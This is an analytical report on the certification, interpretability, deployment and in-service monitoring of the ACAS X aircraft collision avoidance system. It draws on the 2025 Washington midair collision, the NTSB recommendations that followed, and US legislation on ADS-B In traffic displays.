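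The official statements rely mainly on a comparison with TCAS. ICAO told its member states that ACAS Xa would reduce the probability of an NMAC by about 20%, with fewer unnecessary alerts and fewer reversals. This estimate came from the kind of safety simulation used in earlier TCAS studies, and it is close to the results for the two general encounter sets described above. ICAO also stressed that the two systems work together. It consulted countries and international organisations in 2020, and most of the comments in the 57 replies supported the proposal.

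Comparing ACAS X with TCAS made the decision easier, because the committees had to agree only on whether ACAS X was an acceptable replacement for a system already in service, not on how safe a collision avoidance system should be. But an average improvement can hide encounters in which the new system does worse. The FAA's plan therefore called for tests of situations that TCAS handles with special rules, as well as tests with other airspace models and unusual pilot responses.

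In their own account, the developers give more weight to understanding the logic. They relied on policy plots, reviews of individual encounters and flight trials to check whether the advice made sense to people.

The independence of the evaluation is less clear. Katz and colleagues write that other organisations often evaluate a collision avoidance system independently, but they cite a 1983 analysis of TCAS. Lee and colleagues, who include Kochenderfer and another researcher from Lincoln Laboratory, searched for failures as members of the ACAS X validation team. The European evaluations described earlier provide stronger outside evidence.

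Developer and regulator were also closely linked in the United States, because the FAA paid for the work that it later approved. Its 2012 plan lists Kochenderfer, Holland and Olson among the contributors. According to minutes from RTCA (2020), the FAA's certification staff and its programme office jointly asked the committee to consider a change for the coming equipment order. This kind of cooperation is normal in writing aviation standards and gives regulators detailed knowledge of a system, but it also makes the FAA's approval weaker evidence than a judgement by an organisation with no stake in the project.

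### Can anyone trace an advisory to a reason?

Engineers who certify software normally trace each part of the code to a written requirement. When TCAS issues a climb advisory, an investigator can trace it through the pseudocode to a rule, but no rule in the ACAS X table explains why an entry is 0.044. Kochenderfer and colleagues accept this objection in part, writing that a table of values gives little insight into how the system reached a decision and that engineers may not be able to understand such logic directly.

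The team proposing to replace TCAS with ACAS X replied first that many years of adjustment had left TCAS with "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost". An engineer could find the rule behind an advisory but not always the reason for the rule. This criticism does not apply to every rule. The BFU's report on Überlingen, for example, explains why the designers restricted reversals.

The developers also argue that the process that produced the table explains its entries. Every entry follows from the model of flight, the costs and the Bellman recursion, so anyone with all three can recompute it. A reader could check the small worked example by hand, but in the 2011 research table each cost can depend on up to 40 entries one second closer to the conflict, each of which can depend on 40 more. An investigator could reproduce the calculation for a real advisory, but usually could not summarise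 it in a sentence that a pilot would recognise as a reason.

People can no longer examine the reason for each decision separately, but they can examine the assumptions behind all of them. Correcting a wrong assumption changes every entry it affects. When a single advisory looks wrong, however, it can be hard to tell which assumption caused it. In the Run 13 comparison, for example, researchers needed further analysis to trace one doubtful advisory to a poor estimate of the time to conflict.

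Even the assumptions can be only partly examined, because the developers tuned many of the costs by trial and Lepird did not name the performance measures. EUROCAE's summary of the algorithm volume covers tracking and how the system chooses advisories in flight, but does not mention the optimization that produced the table. Unless the developers record why they chose each cost, the justifications for ACAS X could be lost, as they were for TCAS.

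### Fixed tables, learning systems and neural networks

The table does not change in service. Every unit with the same version contains the same numbers, so evidence from simulations and flight tests applies to all of them. Investigators can also replay an incident with the exact logic that was on board.

A system that continued to learn in flight would lose these advantages. Its logic would drift from the version the committees had examined, and units on different aircraft could behave differently. Large simulations take months, so if the logic changed after every flight, the results would be out of date before the simulations finished.

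A neural network that engineers train and freeze before use is closer to a table than one that keeps learning in service. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for the safety of artificial intelligence distinguishes such "learned" systems from "learning" ones, which continue to change. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers systems trained before use but not those that learn in service. Both documents are non-binding guidance.

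Under EASA's approach, an applicant would have to define the conditions in which the network may operate and show that the training data fully represent them. The applicant would also have to show that the network performs well on inputs outside the training data and that small input changes do not cause unstable behaviour.

A network trained to imitate the ACAS X table would meet some of these demands more easily than one trained to recognise aircraft in camera images. The table gives the intended output at every grid point, so engineers can check the network's output at all of them. They would still have to check the network between grid points and decide which differences from the table are acceptable, especially in states that call for a turn, where research networks have matched the table least well.

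The clause that allows equivalent performance would not settle this question, because a network could have the same overall NMAC rate as the table and still give different advice in thousands of states, some of them dangerous. Katz and colleagues expect that certifying neural networks will require new regulatory processes that account for the wider system each network operates in.

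## Installing the system and monitoring it in service

No airline was using ACAS Xa in January 2026, more than seven years after RTCA accepted the first standard, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) final report on the Washington collision. But the International Federation of Airworthiness describes ACAS Xa as already replacing TCAS on commercial aircraft. The NTSB's account is more convincing because it explains why manufacturers had held back and lists no ACAS Xa hardware for the type of jet in the accident.

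Some units may have entered service since then, but probably not many. Walsh (2026) reports in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* that a bill agreed in December 2026 would direct the FAA to plan how to advance ACAS X.

### Why airlines have kept TCAS

According to the NTSB, Boeing and Airbus would not install ACAS Xa before European rules changed in March 2025 because they could not certify it for European airspace. The new rules permit ACAS Xa but do not require it, FlightGlobal reported, and the same is true of American rules.

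Although the FAA no longer accepts new TCAS designs, manufacturers can keep building the existing ones indefinitely. An airline would have to change systems only if it could no longer get parts.

The benefits also give a single airline little reason to hurry. An airline that replaces working TCAS units has to pay for the equipment, its approval and the time aircraft spend on the ground. In return, its crews get fewer alerts (65% fewer in FAA studies cited by the NTSB), and a collision risk that is already very small falls further. ACAS Xa was easier to approve because it coordinates with TCAS, but this also means that an airline that waits keeps the protection it has.

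### How RAs are recorded and checked

Flight recorders supplement the RA reports that ground receivers collect. The FAA's data-sharing programme, which pools recordings from many airlines, reported to the NTSB that recorders capture RAs on nearly 100% of flights but TAs on only about 42%. If a pilot tells a controller about an RA, the controller must also file a report.

Each source answers a different question. The transmitted report shows what the system advised, the flight recorder shows what the pilot did, and radar shows where both aircraft were. Analysts need all three to find the cause of a problem:

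- **Airspace:** RAs cluster in one place while crews follow normal procedures.
- **Training:** the advice was sound, but pilots responded late, weakly or in the wrong direction.
- **Logic:** pilots obeyed, and the aircraft still came too close.

A fault can belong to more than one group. For example, pilots misunderstood the instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which looked like a training problem, but the remedy was to change TCAS.

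Monitoring RAs also misses close encounters near the ground, where TCAS doesn't issue RAs, so analysts have to find those encounters from position data. Around Washington's Reagan National Airport, such data showed 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024, about 390 a month, when an airliner and a helicopter were less than 1 nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. In 85 of these cases, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

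Many of these encounters may have been legal, since position data do not show whether a pilot had the other aircraft in sight. But the NTSB found that the FAA had no standard way to define or track close encounters. In 2021, the FAA also stopped adding reports to its public database of near mid-air collisions, because of a software change.

There are no in-service findings on ACAS Xa itself. The nearest equivalent is the nine-month flight evaluation during development.

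### How often pilots follow the advice

International standards expect pilots to respond as quickly as TCAS assumes, within five seconds for a first RA. Morast (2026), in *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed*, cites a EUROCONTROL study in which nearly half of pilots responded weakly or incorrectly. The figure needs caution because Morast does not give the study's size or define a weak response, and the article promotes traffic displays and mentions "our trials" of them. However, the figure is consistent with the older radar data from Boston.

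The published pilot model for ACAS X allows for slow responses but not for weak or incorrect ones, and a weak response can matter as much as a late one. In the earlier example of a level aircraft with 35 seconds' notice, a pilot who climbs at the advised 1,500 feet per minute gains about 710 feet, while one who reacts on time but climbs at half that rate gains only about 365 feet. ACAS X can detect the slow climb and strengthen its advice, but this helps only if the pilot then climbs faster.

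In EUROCONTROL's simulations, ACAS Xa's advantage over TCAS was larger when one crew ignored its RAs, so poor compliance does not necessarily favour TCAS. However, those tests do not establish how ACAS Xa would perform with the pilots Morast describes.

Developers could add such pilots to the model and recompute the table. Adding a "wrong direction" response to each advisory in the smaller research model would raise the number of response states from 13 to 19 and enlarge the table by almost half. Finding the right probabilities is harder, because all the service data come from crews responding to TCAS, and crews may respond differently to a system that alerts less often and strengthens its advice more.

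### The collision over Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The jet carried TCAS version 7.0. The helicopter had no collision avoidance system, but its transponder answered the jet's interrogations, so TCAS could track it.

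Nineteen seconds before PSA Airlines Flight 5342 collided with US Army PAT25, the jet's crew heard "Traffic, traffic". No resolution advisory (RA) followed, because TCAS blocks all RAs when a descending aircraft is less than 900 feet above the ground. In a presentation to the NTSB's board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Wagner (2026) concludes that TCAS worked as designed.

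A TA does not include the other aircraft's position, so after the warning the pilots would have had to check a display and then search for the helicopter in the dark. According to FAA guidance, pilots need about 12.5 seconds to identify an approaching aircraft, recognise the danger and manoeuvre away, which left less than 7 seconds for anything else.

The height limit dates from a time when aircraft waiting on the ground could trigger RAs in landing aircraft. Modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes a lower limit possible, but according to the NTSB, nobody had lowered the limit.

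ACAS Xa has the same height limits, so it would not have issued an RA either. In a simulation of the accident, its TA came eight seconds earlier than the one from TCAS. MIT Lincoln Laboratory also simulated the encounter with lower limits and with ACAS Xr, the rotorcraft version, on the helicopter:

| System on the jet | System on the helicopter | Reduction in NMAC risk |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS, with RAs down to 300 feet | None | More than 65% |
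| ACAS Xa, with RAs down to 300 feet | None | More than 90% |
| TCAS, with its present limits | Draft version of ACAS Xr | More than 50% |

Most of the improvement in the second row came from lowering the limit. If the reductions were exactly 65% and 90%, lowering the limit would remove 65 percentage points of the risk and the new logic would remove another 25, or about 70% of the risk that TCAS left at the lower limit.

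The third row also depends on a limit, because the draft ACAS Xr stops alerting below 200 feet. Forty-eight seconds before the collision, the helicopter was at only about 260 feet. The laboratory found that lowering the limit to 100 feet would make the system significantly more effective.

These results cover variations of a single encounter, with at least 100 runs for each condition, and the simulated pilots always obeyed RAs after five seconds. They do not show how many unwanted RAs a 300-foot limit would cause during normal landings, and the risk of such RAs is the main argument against lowering the limit. A lower limit could also make the system rely on its stored costs where they are least accurate, because the costs in the published research versions do not account for the ban on descending near the ground.

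### What the NTSB recommended

In letters sent in February 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked the FAA to:

- require the appropriate version of ACAS X on new aircraft that must now carry TCAS;
- require airlines to retrofit it to existing aircraft;
- study whether ACAS Xa could safely issue TAs and RAs at lower heights and, if so, require the revised version on all these aircraft;
- require ACAS Xr on all rotorcraft in Class B airspace, which surrounds the busiest airports, once the standard is ready;
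- add the other aircraft's direction, distance, relative height and vertical movement to spoken TAs;
- notify the people involved soon after an RA or a near mid-air collision, while the data are still available.

The NTSB cannot impose these changes. The FAA would have to write the rules, and some of the technology is not ready. When the NTSB published its report, the ACAS Xr standard was still a draft, its final height limit was undecided, and no equipment was available.

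Work on the limits for ACAS Xa is further along. After the collision, RTCA's committee set up a special team to study them. The pilots Rorie and Sadler consulted all favoured lower limits, provided that lowering them did not significantly increase nuisance alerts close to the ground. Simulations of ordinary approaches and departures will be needed to determine whether that condition can be met.

### Traffic displays and the bills in Congress

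Congress has concentrated on a different technology. Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B) has two parts. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's satellite-derived position, and most controlled airspace in the United States requires it. ADS-B In receives these broadcasts and can show nearby traffic on a cockpit display. The NTSB compared the warnings that such displays could have given with the one the jet's crew received:

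| Equipment | Time before the collision | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS on the jet (actual) | 19 seconds | "Traffic, traffic" |
| ADS-B In display on the jet (simulated) | 59 and 35 seconds | Direction, relative height and distance |
| Tablet application on the helicopter (simulated) | 48 seconds | Direction, relative height and distance |

The helicopter was not broadcasting its position, but ground stations could have relayed its radar position to a display in the jet. The helicopter's crew had tablets that could show traffic, but their helmets could not play the tablets' audio. Other pilots in the unit told investigators that they did not watch the tablets when flying low on these routes.

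An earlier warning gives pilots more time to look, but the display does not show them how to avoid a collision. The FAA warns pilots not to use it for that purpose unless the equipment is specifically approved for it. The display does not coordinate the two crews, so both could choose to descend. It also relies on broadcast data, which ACAS X verifies before use.

News coverage can blur this distinction. The German aviation site airliners.de called ADS-B In an "anti-collision system" in its 2026 headline *US-Fluggesellschaften rüsten Flugzeuge mit Anti-Kollisionssystem nach*. The article cites the head of Acron Technologies, which supplies the system, as saying that some US airlines are installing it before any law requires them to. American Airlines already has it on more than 300 Airbus A321s.

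The Senate passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, and the House passed a rival bill, the ALERT Act, in April 2026. The NTSB objected that the House bill did not fully implement its recommendations on lower height limits. On 7 December 2026, negotiators announced a compromise under which aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out would also need ADS-B In by the end of 2031, and larger aircraft would need it built into the cockpit. According to IANS's *US lawmakers reach aviation safety deal* (2026), some operators could seek up to two more years for the built-in equipment, and Congress had not yet passed the agreement.

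The compromise therefore sets a deadline for traffic displays but, as Walsh describes it, requires only a plan for ACAS X. It could still help ACAS X indirectly. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), military aircraft on routine and training flights would no longer be exempt from broadcasting their positions. ACAS Xa can use those broadcasts to track these aircraft more accurately.

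### Getting a revised table into aircraft

In 2019 the SESAR Joint Undertaking expected the new method to allow faster development and easier maintenance of the documentation. A new table is quick to compute, but it then has to go through the same approvals as the original. Each manufacturer has to load and verify it, and airlines have to install it in their aircraft.

Experience with TCAS shows that the last step can take many years. The jet in the Washington collision still had version 7.0 more than sixteen years after version 7.1 was approved, although the difference did not matter in that encounter. American rules allow even older equipment. According to Maggard, an airliner fitted with an enhanced form of version 6.04A before May 2003 may keep it as long as the unit can be repaired. Europe made version 7.1 compulsory in 2015. A table would spread no faster than these versions unless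 regulators required it or airlines saw a reason to pay for it.

The height limits are an early test of how easily ACAS X can be changed. In the development version that Asmar described, the limits were online costs, so changing them would not require a new table. Yet fourteen months after the collision, the committee's team was still gathering pilots' opinions. Most of the work is deciding whether the change is safe and acceptable, and the new method does little to shorten that work.

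Airlines may also delay adopting the system if they expect a change, since they could soon have to update the version they install. The only completed revision of the standard took about three years, and no airline was using the system at the time. Nobody has yet had to update ACAS Xa across an airline fleet, so the claim that it is easier to maintain has not been tested in airline service.
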